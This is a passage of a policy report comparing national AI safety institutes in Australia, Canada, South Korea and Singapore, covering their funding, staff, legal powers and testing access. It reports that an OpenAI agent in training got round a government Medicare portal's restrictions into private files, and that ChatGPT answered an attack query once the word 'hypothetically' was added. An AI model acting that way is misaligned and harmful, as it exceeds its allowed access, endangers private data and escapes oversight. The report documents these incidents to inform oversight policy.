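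The institute had two projects under way. One, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, studied what can go wrong when AI agents interact unsupervised. Two agents that each behave well alone may produce an unexpected result together, so testing them separately can miss the danger. The other, with CSIRO, was on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with their users' goals and values. Both projects address serious questions, and sharing them with outside researchers is sensible for a new body. But neither tests a named model, and "national testing capability" still mainly described what the institute was meant to become. The department also refers to joint testing exercises with other countries and memorandums with frontier AI companies. Such a memorandum need not include a right to test anything before release, as Japan's agreement with Anthropic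 shows.

Weatherall welcomed the institute as a critical step but doubted its budget was enough. Speakers at the forum had called for much more money, with strong support from the audience. Weatherall noted that even the British budget looked insignificant next to the US$19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. She thought Australia also needed other things, including computing power for public-interest research and a legal duty of care for online services.

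The government was already changing course. That same month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that it would try to legislate national standards for AI companies and data centres, according to a later report in Information Age. *From patchwork to playbook*, by the lawyers Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), records that both houses of parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August. Both steps came before the public learned what an OpenAI model had done in June.

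### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal, a government website with statistics about Australia's public health insurance. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Australia thành lập cơ quan quản lý an toàn AI* gives the date. The model was a prototype still in training, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The agent got round the portal's restrictions and entered a section that held private files.

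The damage appears to have been slight. James Mayger of Bloomberg reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) that the model had not reached sensitive personal data, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. The delay was more serious, because OpenAI told the government only in September, by writing to a general email address that officials checked once a day. If the model had opened a way for others to get in, the government would not have known to close it for almost three months. The choice of address suggests that OpenAI either did not know whom to tell or did not try hard to find out.

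Published accounts mention no role for the institute in discovering the intrusion, handling OpenAI's message or leading the review that followed, though it may have advised other agencies in private. It could hardly have prevented the incident. Its head had started work a month before, and institutes that test models before release usually receive them when training is finished or nearly finished. This model did the damage during training, before any outside evaluator had seen it, so even the kind of access the British institute has would probably have come too late.

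OpenAI would have had a better chance of preventing the intrusion if it had kept the model from reaching the internet, watched what it did and stopped the training run when it misbehaved. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company had since added monitoring that lets staff do this. He apologised again and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Mandatory reporting could have shortened the delay but would not have stopped the intrusion.

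It remains unclear whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Several Australian experts wanted it prosecuted. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

### The rapid review and the committee

In September, the government commissioned a rapid review led by the prime minister's department. It published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

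This commits the government to less than it might seem, because the most important recommendations only ask it to consider or explore something. It would consider mandatory reports, with deadlines, when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend or an agent causes a cyber incident, and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. One suggestion is a new "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would be guilty if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would then not need to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, which would be difficult when an AI agent directly caused it.

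The parliamentary committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. Such experts could have learned about the Medicare portal within days and reported it, if they had been free to speak. The committee also wanted any company that trains models in Australia to be required to give the security agencies early access to them, which leaves open how much the AI Safety Institute would see.

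### Six duties and a separate regulator

On 10 November, Albanese and three of his ministers announced that companies offering frontier models in Australia would have to meet new legal duties. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. A company would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
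2. identify and manage the serious risks of its models;
3. allow independent evaluation of its models;
4. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
5. maintain and publish a framework for safety and security;
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first and fourth respond most directly to the Medicare incident. The third would change the institute's position most, because a company could no longer simply refuse to be tested. The European Union's AI Office already has comparable powers.

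A separate regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". *Báo Quảng Ninh* compares it to eSafety, the online safety regulator that Australia created in 2015 and that describes itself as the first of its kind in the world. The institute would remain an advisory body. According to Piper Alderman, it would provide technical expertise and oversight as global standards develop. Information Age reports officials as saying that the institute would also carry out the independent assessments itself. These accounts are compatible, but they imply very different amounts of work. The institute could advise the regulator by reviewing tests that other people have done, but it would need its own evaluators and computers to do the testing itself.

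Keeping the testers apart from the regulator lets a small technical staff concentrate on models and leave legal disputes to others. But companies will know that the institute's findings may reach a body that can fine them, and they may be less open with the institute than with its British counterpart. The review and the committee both identified this problem in incident reporting and favoured limits on the use of what a company discloses, so that it would not be punished on the basis of its own report. The November announcement does not mention such limits, and nobody appears to have proposed the same protection for what evaluators find.

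None of the six duties is law yet. The government had not published a draft bill when it announced them. It expected to give further details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the legislation in 2027. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement gives no start date for the duties, no penalty amounts and no threshold for deciding which companies are covered. The announcement describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which is too vague to enforce.

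The threshold at which duties apply to a model will affect the institute's work. Parliament could base it on the amount of computing used to train the model, which developers can report before anyone tests it. This is simple, but it may miss a dangerous model trained with less computing. A threshold based on what a model can do would be closer to the real concern, but someone would have to measure those capabilities before the duties applied, and the institute would be the obvious candidate.

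### What the committee added

The committee published its final report in late November, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), dated 2 December, notes that these do not change the law either. The committee wants independent evaluators embedded in AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. This would go well beyond the usual pre-release test, because evaluators could also follow a model during training, which was when the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal.

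OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so although Australia can set conditions for selling a model to Australians, it would struggle to place its own staff in a laboratory in California. The committee suggests that companies training abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. Australia would then rely on British or American evaluators for much of the information, and on those governments' willingness to share it. It cannot take that willingness for granted, because the US Center stopped publishing its assessments in the summer of 2026.

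The government is trying to persuade companies to train models in Australia, which it believes would give it more "access and influence". OpenAI is already involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney. But a company that found the conditions too strict could train elsewhere, or delay releasing a model in Australia. The committee heard evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut a country off from advanced models, even when the supplier is in an allied country. A government that badly wants the data centres may also be reluctant to enforce the duties strictly.

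The committee recommended more money for the institute, but the government published no increase with its announcement. The original A$8.8 million a year is about US$6 million, less than a quarter of IFP's estimate for a limited American programme. Australia could save money by using British methods and testing only a few models a year, perhaps concentrating on risks that matter particularly to it. It would still need people who can tell whether a company or a foreign institute has tested a model properly. On the day of the announcement, Prins Ralson, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people were in the plan.

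## Canada: a research funder with a small government core

Canada has many of the experts that Australia is short of, but most of them work at universities and research institutes. These institutes include Amii in Edmonton, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Mila in Montréal, which was founded by Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. When the Canadian government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, it chose to fund such researchers rather than compete with the institutes and universities for staff. More than half of the original budget goes to a research charity. The government kept a small office and some projects of its own.

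François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, had first raised the idea at Bletchley Park a year earlier. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, reported that the mandate included testing models, but that officials had not yet decided which risks to test for or whether to ask for models before release. The institute's broader stated goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced AI, from impersonation and fraud to systems that escape human oversight.

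The institute sits inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. Champagne hoped the institute would build trust in AI, so that more companies would adopt it and become more productive. As in Australia, the department that promotes AI also controls the institute that is supposed to examine it.

Canada's institute has no regulatory power, and the bill that might have given its findings some force never passed. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have imposed duties on companies responsible for high-impact AI systems and allowed a minister to order audits. The bill was still in committee when the institute opened, and it lapsed when the session of Parliament ended in January 2025. A voluntary code of conduct from 2023 remained, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

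### Where the C$50 million goes

The federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$50 million over five years for the institute. At the launch that November, the government announced that it would give C$27 million to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that also runs much of the national AI strategy.

The government has not said clearly whether the C$27 million is part of the C$50 million, but it almost certainly is. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, calls CIFAR's programme a "key component" of the institute and mentions no other source of money. Hemmadi describes the C$27 million as CIFAR's funding for its part of the programme.

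That leaves C$23 million, or C$4.6 million (roughly US$3.3 million) a year, for the office in ISED, government research projects, any computing and Canada's work in the International Network. At the American cost per head that IFP uses, the whole annual sum would employ about nine technical staff, with nothing left for computing. Canadian salaries are lower, so the money might employ more people, but much of it pays for other things. The Australian comparisons that put the two countries' funding at about the same level therefore include money that Canada gives to outside researchers.

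The government does not appear to publish the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's headcount, its annual spending or the name of its head. The institute's web page gives an email address and describes its partners, but not its staff. CIFAR's side is more open, and its directors are Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto. The government also does not appear to have published an assessment like the Japanese Cabinet Office's, so outsiders cannot check what Canada's institute can do.

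### Who does the research

The clearest official description of Canada's institute is in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to prepare the minister for questions in Parliament. A dedicated office in the department leads "policy coordination and international engagement", and other organisations do most of the research, in two streams.

CIFAR manages the stream in which researchers propose the work. In June 2025, CIFAR announced ten Catalyst grants, which are meant for risky ideas with large potential benefits. In November it added two Solution Networks, which are larger teams that work together for longer. One studies the effects of AI-generated material on the justice system, where a judge may have to decide whether a recording is genuine. The other seeks ways to reduce dialect bias, which makes AI models work less well for linguistic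 minorities.

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the 12 projects cost C$2.4 million, an average of C$200,000 each. If CIFAR's C$27 million has to last five years, it could spend an average of C$5.4 million a year, and the first year's awards used less than half of that. This does not prove that CIFAR was slow, because new programmes take time to start and the contribution also helps the three national institutes hire staff scientists to work on safety.

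In February 2026 CIFAR committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the British institute. Four Canadian projects will each receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One of them, by Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto, will train models on simulated data from particle physics. Kahn will know the patterns in this data because he will put them there, which should make it easier to tell whether a model has learned them or is only imitating surface features. This is hard to tell with ordinary training data because nobody fully knows the patterns behind it.

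Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta is closer to an evaluator's daily work. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every million conversations. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce around 100 failures daily. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods that other fields use to estimate how often very rare events happen. If these methods work for language models, any institute could use them to compare models that look equally safe in ordinary tests.

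In the other stream, the government chooses the subjects, and the National Research Council (NRC), a federal research organisation, carries out the projects with partners in Canada and abroad. The institute had started 13 projects by late 2025, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. This stream is Canada's closest equivalent to an in-house testing arm, because the NRC has its own scientists and can work on a question that a minister considers urgent. The government has published little about the projects' results.

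Canada's institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of a named model on its own, but it has taken part in joint testing exercises, to which it contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. CIFAR's annual review features a study in which the Vector Institute compared the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. The study shows that Canadian researchers can run large evaluations, but the Vector Institute is not a government body, and a government would want to know about more than reliability.

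*Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, nevertheless lists technical evaluation of advanced models first among the institute's three core activities. That order probably reflects the institute's mandate more than its published work. In July 2026 the institute released its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose when they report their results. The guidance is useful, though the institute had few results of its own to apply it to.

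### The OpenAI inquiry

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot dead eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June because of worrying conversations but had not told the police, and she had opened a second account. In early March Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Solomon then said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise his office, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). The government wanted an answer quickly.

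On 10 April, Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* quotes him correcting himself less than three weeks later, when he told reporters that the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI". The talks also covered sensitive information about the company's algorithms.

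Almost two months after the minister's announcement, the institute was still negotiating over what it could see. Solomon had warned OpenAI that it must protect children "or the hammer comes down", and the public was on his side. A government without legal powers of inspection will rarely have more leverage than this. Solomon also said the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate". Because the institute needed OpenAI's agreement to get that information, the company could influence when the government would be ready to regulate it.

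In September the American magazine Mother Jones published details of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. Solomon had not known what they contained, according to ABC Color's *Canadá cuestiona a OpenAI sobre chats de autora de la matanza* (2026). Mother Jones reported that in one conversation ChatGPT refused a request about an attack on a university campus but answered after she added the word "hypothetically".

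The institute could have looked for this kind of weakness without OpenAI's permission, because ChatGPT is open to the public. Testers could have made dangerous requests plainly, then as fiction or hypothetical questions, and compared how often it complied. They would have been testing the current version rather than the one she used, but they could have shown whether the problem remained.

Such a test would not have explained why OpenAI did not call the police. Its software had flagged her account, and human reviewers had decided not to report it. To judge that decision, the institute needed the company's rules, and probably records of how its staff had applied them to other cases. Expert evaluators could not get these by testing the model from outside. They needed a legal right to see them or OpenAI's consent. The government does not appear to have published the institute's report.

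### More money in 2026, mostly for research

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. It promised the institute C$50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) describes this as a top-up for an existing programme, so it seems to be in addition to the original C$50 million.

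*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, does not specify how many years the new money covers or how it will be divided among the institute's partners. If it covers five years and CIFAR receives the same share as before, the budget for work outside CIFAR would double to C$9.2 million a year. If CIFAR receives none of it, that budget would reach C$14.6 million a year, or about US$10.5 million, slightly more than the US Center's annual appropriation. The larger budget would be enough for a small permanent testing team, if the government chose to hire one.

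The strategy also announces a certification programme to help Canadians recognise trustworthy AI products. Companies might then fix faults the institute finds in order to keep their certificates. But the government has not given the institute the job of testing products for the programme. Nor has it set a date for new laws, as Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy* points out.

Canada has since put far more into developing safer AI than into examining existing AI. In September it joined Germany in promising up to C$300 million for LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to build a different kind of AI meant to be trustworthy from the start. Canada's share, C$150 million according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026), is three times the institute's original budget. If LawZero succeeds, it could matter much more than test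 reports, but it will not help the government decide whether a hospital or a tax office should use a model on sale now.

The institute's next funding was also for research. On 3 December Solomon gave it C$2 million to study AI-enabled cyberattacks and defences against them, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). A few days earlier, the government had disclosed an attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations.

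In June 2026 Canada gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, a powerful restricted model. The access went to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's electronic intelligence agency, rather than to the institute. In BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*, Solomon said this would help Canada's cyber defenders understand vulnerabilities and protect government services. The Centre therefore uses the model to find flaws in Canadian systems. The minister did not mention a role for the institute in assessing whether the model itself is safe, though the two bodies may cooperate privately.

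The institute's own agreement with a developer is a memorandum with Cohere, a Toronto company, on safety research and testing. Before the launch, Cohere's head of government affairs, Melika Carroll, told Hemmadi that testing takes up start-ups' time and resources, and that they would be more willing to take part if the tests covered issues their customers cared about, such as privacy and bias. This is a fair point for a small company selling to businesses, but it also shows a weakness of voluntary testing, since developers can favour evaluations that help their sales and avoid those that might delay a product.

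### Can a government borrow its experts?

Canada's reliance on grants has several advantages. The government would struggle to hire people like Bengio or Papernot as civil servants, but for about C$200,000 it can fund a university project and keep some contact with its researchers. CIFAR's programme involved more than 55 experts in its first year. Some of their students may later work for the government, and methods such as Jiang's would be useful in every country. Academics are also freer than officials to publish results that embarrass a company or a minister.

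Britain also funds outside research, through the Alignment Project for example, but it has a large staff of its own who can tell which academic results matter for the next model and test them on it immediately. A government without enough such people may pay for excellent research and have nobody ready to use it.

Grants are also slow. CIFAR announced its first Catalyst projects seven months after the institute opened, but an institute asked to test a new model before release may have only weeks. Researchers with grants need not drop their projects to answer a minister's urgent question. A developer willing to show an unreleased model to a few officials under a confidentiality agreement may also not want to share it with several university laboratories.

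The institutes' independence could also become a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic promised $10 million to Canadian institutions, including credits for its Claude models at Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute (Nichols, 2026, *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*). Free use of a leading model helps researchers and does not buy their conclusions. But if the government asked one of these institutes to judge a Claude model, the institute would be assessing a company whose support it had received.

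The NRC projects answer some of these objections, since the government can direct them and the NRC's scientists already work for it. Canada could build on this with an organisation smaller than Britain's. A dozen permanent evaluators with computers and security clearances could test models themselves and call in academics for particular problems. The new C$50 million could probably pay for such a group, though the OpenAI inquiry suggests the group would also need a legal right to information from companies.

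The government has instead sought much of this capacity abroad. In September 2026 Solomon and his G7 counterparts discussed a "technology stability board", an international body that would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. By December he considered the board urgent but could not confirm that anyone would create it. Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Canada also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere joined it too.

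On 13 October Canada renewed its partnership with Britain on AI security. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) lists Canada's contribution as "AI research strengths" and Britain's as expertise in testing and evaluation. The two countries will regularly exchange information about frontier models and ways of evaluating them. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

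## South Korea: an institute named in law

Ministers set up the institutes in Japan, Australia and Canada. South Korea's has a firmer legal basis because the National Assembly gave it its own article in the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act also imposes safety duties on developers of very large models, but a ministry enforces them rather than the institute. Eight months after the act took effect, the institute had only six people who evaluated models.

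### A unit inside a research organisation

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research organisation. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, is a computer scientist from Seoul Women's University who specialises in ethical and trustworthy AI, according to MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024). He was still in the post two years later.

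Before the institute opened, the plan was to start with ten ETRI staff and some secondees and add about 20 people later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. One of the institute's three goals was to help Korean AI companies make their products safe. When it opened, Kim promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and said he wanted Korean companies to face no obstacles abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*.

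The plan implies a staff of about 30, but Edaily counted six technical evaluators in September 2026. Both figures can be right, because the institute has many other tasks. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* lists policy research, responses to national security risks, advice to companies and assessments of AI's impact. Edaily compared the six evaluators with the British institute's whole staff of 200, which exaggerates the gap. Counting only the British institute's technical staff, the ratio is closer to one to 17 than one to 33.

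The institute's own budget is harder to establish. The science ministry planned to spend 27.4 billion won (about US$20 million) on AI safety and trust as a whole in 2027, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표* (2026). The institute's share is presumably smaller. Even the whole sum is less than the US$26 million that IFP considers necessary for a limited American testing programme.

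### The institute's place in the act

The National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, giving a legal basis to an institute that had opened a month earlier. In the English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026), Article 12 covers the AI Safety Institute and follows an article on an AI Policy Center. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the minister of science and ICT is to "establish, designate, or operate" these bodies. The AI Safety Institute's job is to research and analyse safety risks and to work on cooperation.

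The details are in an enforcement decree, a set of rules the government issues under the act. The draft decree covered the institute's designation and operation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*. The government therefore has considerable freedom to shape the institute.

Article 12 gives the institute a legal mandate to exist and do research, but no power to demand a model or a document or to punish a company that refuses. If the institute wants to test an American model that is not yet on sale, the article gives it an official reason to ask, but the developer can still say no.

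The act gives the ministry some powers of compulsion. Article 40 provides for investigations and Article 43 for administrative fines. Companies can be fined for refusing a government inspection or ignoring a corrective order, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The institute could advise the ministry's inspectors, and its advice might matter a great deal in a technical case, but it cannot start one on its own authority.

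Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* described the institute as overseeing "safety and trust-related assessments", which suggests more authority than its director claims. Kim said in November 2026 that the institute neither approves nor stops releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function.

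In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, proposed expanding the institute's role by amending Article 12 to authorise tests of AI systems already in use. The institute would test models in sensitive sectors, track failures and publish its findings. ITIF preferred this to requiring companies to produce a lot of paperwork before anything had gone wrong.

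The proposal has merit, but the institute can already test chatbots that anyone can buy. It would help most if it came with a duty to publish and access to records of real failures that outsiders cannot see, such as errors made by a hospital's diagnostic system. Testing after release would also be too late for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Duties for very large models

Article 32 of the act requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents. They submit the results to the minister, according to an analysis from the Taiwanese university NYCU.

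These duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The draft safety notice also added criteria based on risk, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the standard, though the government expected some to do so soon. Leading developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so the ministry may find it hard to tell which models have reached the threshold.

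Korean developers will probably stay below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for some time. The government planned to support the leading teams in its national AI model project with about 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips in the second half of 2026. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1,000 of them would take just over three years to reach the threshold. A company could reach it sooner with its own chips. Still, for now Article 32 mainly concerns foreign developers, whom the institute finds hardest to reach.

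Officials called these duties a world first, although the European Union had already passed a law covering such models. The Ministry of Science and ICT also promised companies a grace period of at least a year, according to its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, so the first fines cannot come before late January 2027.

In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min considers the act "largely an empty shell" that shields companies from any real burden. Min expects meaningful oversight to come from the country's data protection law instead, because an agency enforces it. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Frederico Costa, an Amazon Web Services executive, defended the slow start at a conference in October 2026, saying it was right to give guidance before enforcing the rules. Amazon has an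 interest in gentle enforcement, but Costa is right that companies need to know what a rule means before anyone fines them for breaking it. The year-long grace period will be worthwhile if the ministry uses it to prepare for enforcement.

There is reason to doubt that it has, at least for another part of the act. The law has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which covers fields such as medicine, lending and recruitment. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans must work out for itself whether these rules apply, and can ask the ministry if unsure. By September 2026 the ministry had received only about ten such requests, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026).

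The National Information Society Agency (NIA), rather than the AI Safety Institute, handles much of the work on high-impact AI. All eight NIA staff responsible for this work also had other duties, and the agency planned for it to take up about 30% of their workload (최, 2026, *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*). The agency's head admitted that staffing had been inadequate and said he would consider hiring more people.

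### What the institute has tested

Despite its size, South Korea's institute has done more testing than Japan's did in its first two years. Its most important work is evaluating the safety of models in the national AI project, through which the government helps Korean companies build models that can compete with American and Chinese ones. In an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, Kim, the institute's director, also listed assessments for Kakao, a large Korean internet company, and for the National Assembly, both before they put AI to use.

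The national project shows how an institute can get access without legal powers. The government supplies the teams with scarce chips, so they have good reason to cooperate with its evaluators. In August 2026 the government chose Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research from four teams for the next stage. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert opinion for 35 and users' opinion for 25, according to 오마이뉴스's *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다*. LG's team did well with the experts partly because of how it managed risks. Safety could therefore affect who received more chips, but only as part of the experts' 35 points, and it is unclear how much the institute's findings contributed.

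The institute also tests foreign models. 정 (2026) visited its offices in October and described in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* how it tests the latest Korean and foreign models for cyberattack skills, national security risks and unsupervised actions by AI agents. Kim did not name the foreign models or give any scores in his interview, so outsiders cannot compare the results with Japan's published scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

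The institute can contribute tests in Korean, which Britain and America are unlikely to do. Kim said a model's safety results can differ between English and Korean. A model might, for example, refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Korean. He wants other countries to accept Korean results, which would spare companies from repeating similar tests in every market.

In January 2026 the Korea AI Safety Institute hosted American officials and scientists for four days of talks on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It presented software that automatically writes test questions about such weapons, which matters for a team of six because nobody has to write every question by hand. It also presented a platform for running benchmarks and red teaming on a larger scale, and showed how it tests agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can do no harm.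 The institute had already studied agent safety with a research body in Singapore and compared methods with the Japanese institute at their October workshop.

Testing agents is more expensive. In a simple cyber test, a model gets one security puzzle, but in a realistic one it has to find a weakness, enter a system and reach its target. The realistic test takes much longer, and testers have to run it many times because the model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Kim has asked the government for a sealed test facility with its own computers, which Korean companies could also use.

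He does not think the institute can run every evaluation itself. Testing whether a model helps with dangerous chemicals and testing whether it makes teenagers dependent require different experts, so he wants specialist companies to do much of the testing. This is sensible, but a testing company that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to report bad results to them.

### Has the law made a difference?

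The act gives the institute some protection against abolition. Deleting Article 12 would require a vote in the National Assembly, while a minister in Australia or Canada could close the national institute without a parliamentary vote. But if the Korean minister may "designate" a body for the role, as the Stimson Center's summary suggests, the work could move from ETRI to another organisation. The institute could also lose most of its staff while keeping its place in the law.

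The law also does not make the institute fully independent. The science ministry is responsible for the institute and also runs the national AI project. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in September 2026 that South Korea was in no position to slow down AI development. If the institute found a serious fault in one of the project's models, it would have to report it to the ministry that had backed the model. Because the institute is part of ETRI, it is further removed from ministers than the Australian and Canadian institutes, which are inside government departments. However, it recruits through ETRI, so it is probably less free to offer the salaries that good evaluators can command.

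The law has not brought much money either. In October, Lee Joo-hee, a member of parliament from the ruling Democratic Party, pointed out that the ministry planned to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027. This was 224 times the budget for safety and trust, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ratio proves little by itself, because data centres cost far more than tests. The six evaluators are better evidence that the institute is too small. The ministry said it would announce a safety plan in December.

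Some safety funding also goes to other bodies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov't barely dips toe* found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 directly addressed harms, and the media regulator runs both. A science ministry official said the 2027 budget proposal contained one such project, or more if projects on safety and reliability were included. One of the regulator's projects is a platform where people can report AI errors and misuse, and the institute plans to open a similar portal in early 2027. In November the institute also recruited 80 volunteers to report problems. These reports may reveal faults that laboratory tests miss, but institute staff have to check them.

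Access to unreleased models has changed least. Ten months after the act came into force, Kim said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something, and that South Korea would have to secure access through diplomacy and new rules.

New rules would probably amend the same act. In November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to 오마이뉴스's *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. The committee made an exception for defence and national security, which the act does not cover and which will get separate legislation. The institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks may therefore come partly under another law.

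In August, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and colleagues proposed an amendment that would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted it among nine bills proposed in little more than a month to change the act. The amendment could give the government a stronger reason to demand access to models before release. But deciding which models are that dangerous, and checking them again after every update, would take far more testing than six people can do.

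## Singapore: a university-based institute and the joint tests it helps to run

Singapore made an existing research centre its national AI safety institute, whereas South Korea set up a new institute and then wrote it into law. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) took on the role on 22 May 2024, the day after Singapore signed the Seoul statement, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Since then, only two members of the International Network, Singapore and Britain, have helped lead all three of its published joint testing exercises.

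### A digital trust centre with a new job

Singapore's government announced the centre in June 2022 to develop technology for sharing data safely, protecting privacy and proving identity online, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. Such technology might let two hospitals study their patients' records together without either seeing the other's. The centre was also supposed to train specialists and help local companies. It took on AI safety two years later.

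According to its *About Us* page, the Digital Trust Centre has a S$50 million grant that started on 1 October 2022. The money comes from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates Singapore's technology and media industries. The Edge Markets reported that when the government first promised the money, it planned to spend it over five years. At that rate, the centre would receive S$10 million (US$7 million to US$8 million) a year, and the grant would run out in autumn 2027.

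This is slightly more than Australia gives its institute, but the two figures are not comparable because Singapore's grant predates its AI safety institute and pays for the whole centre, including the work on privacy and identity. Unless the government has added money since, the institute has less than S$10 million a year.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, estimate that 12 people from Singapore co-wrote each of the two long technical reports on the joint exercises. Nine names appear in both, which suggests a fairly stable team of about a dozen, though some of them may work for IMDA rather than the university.

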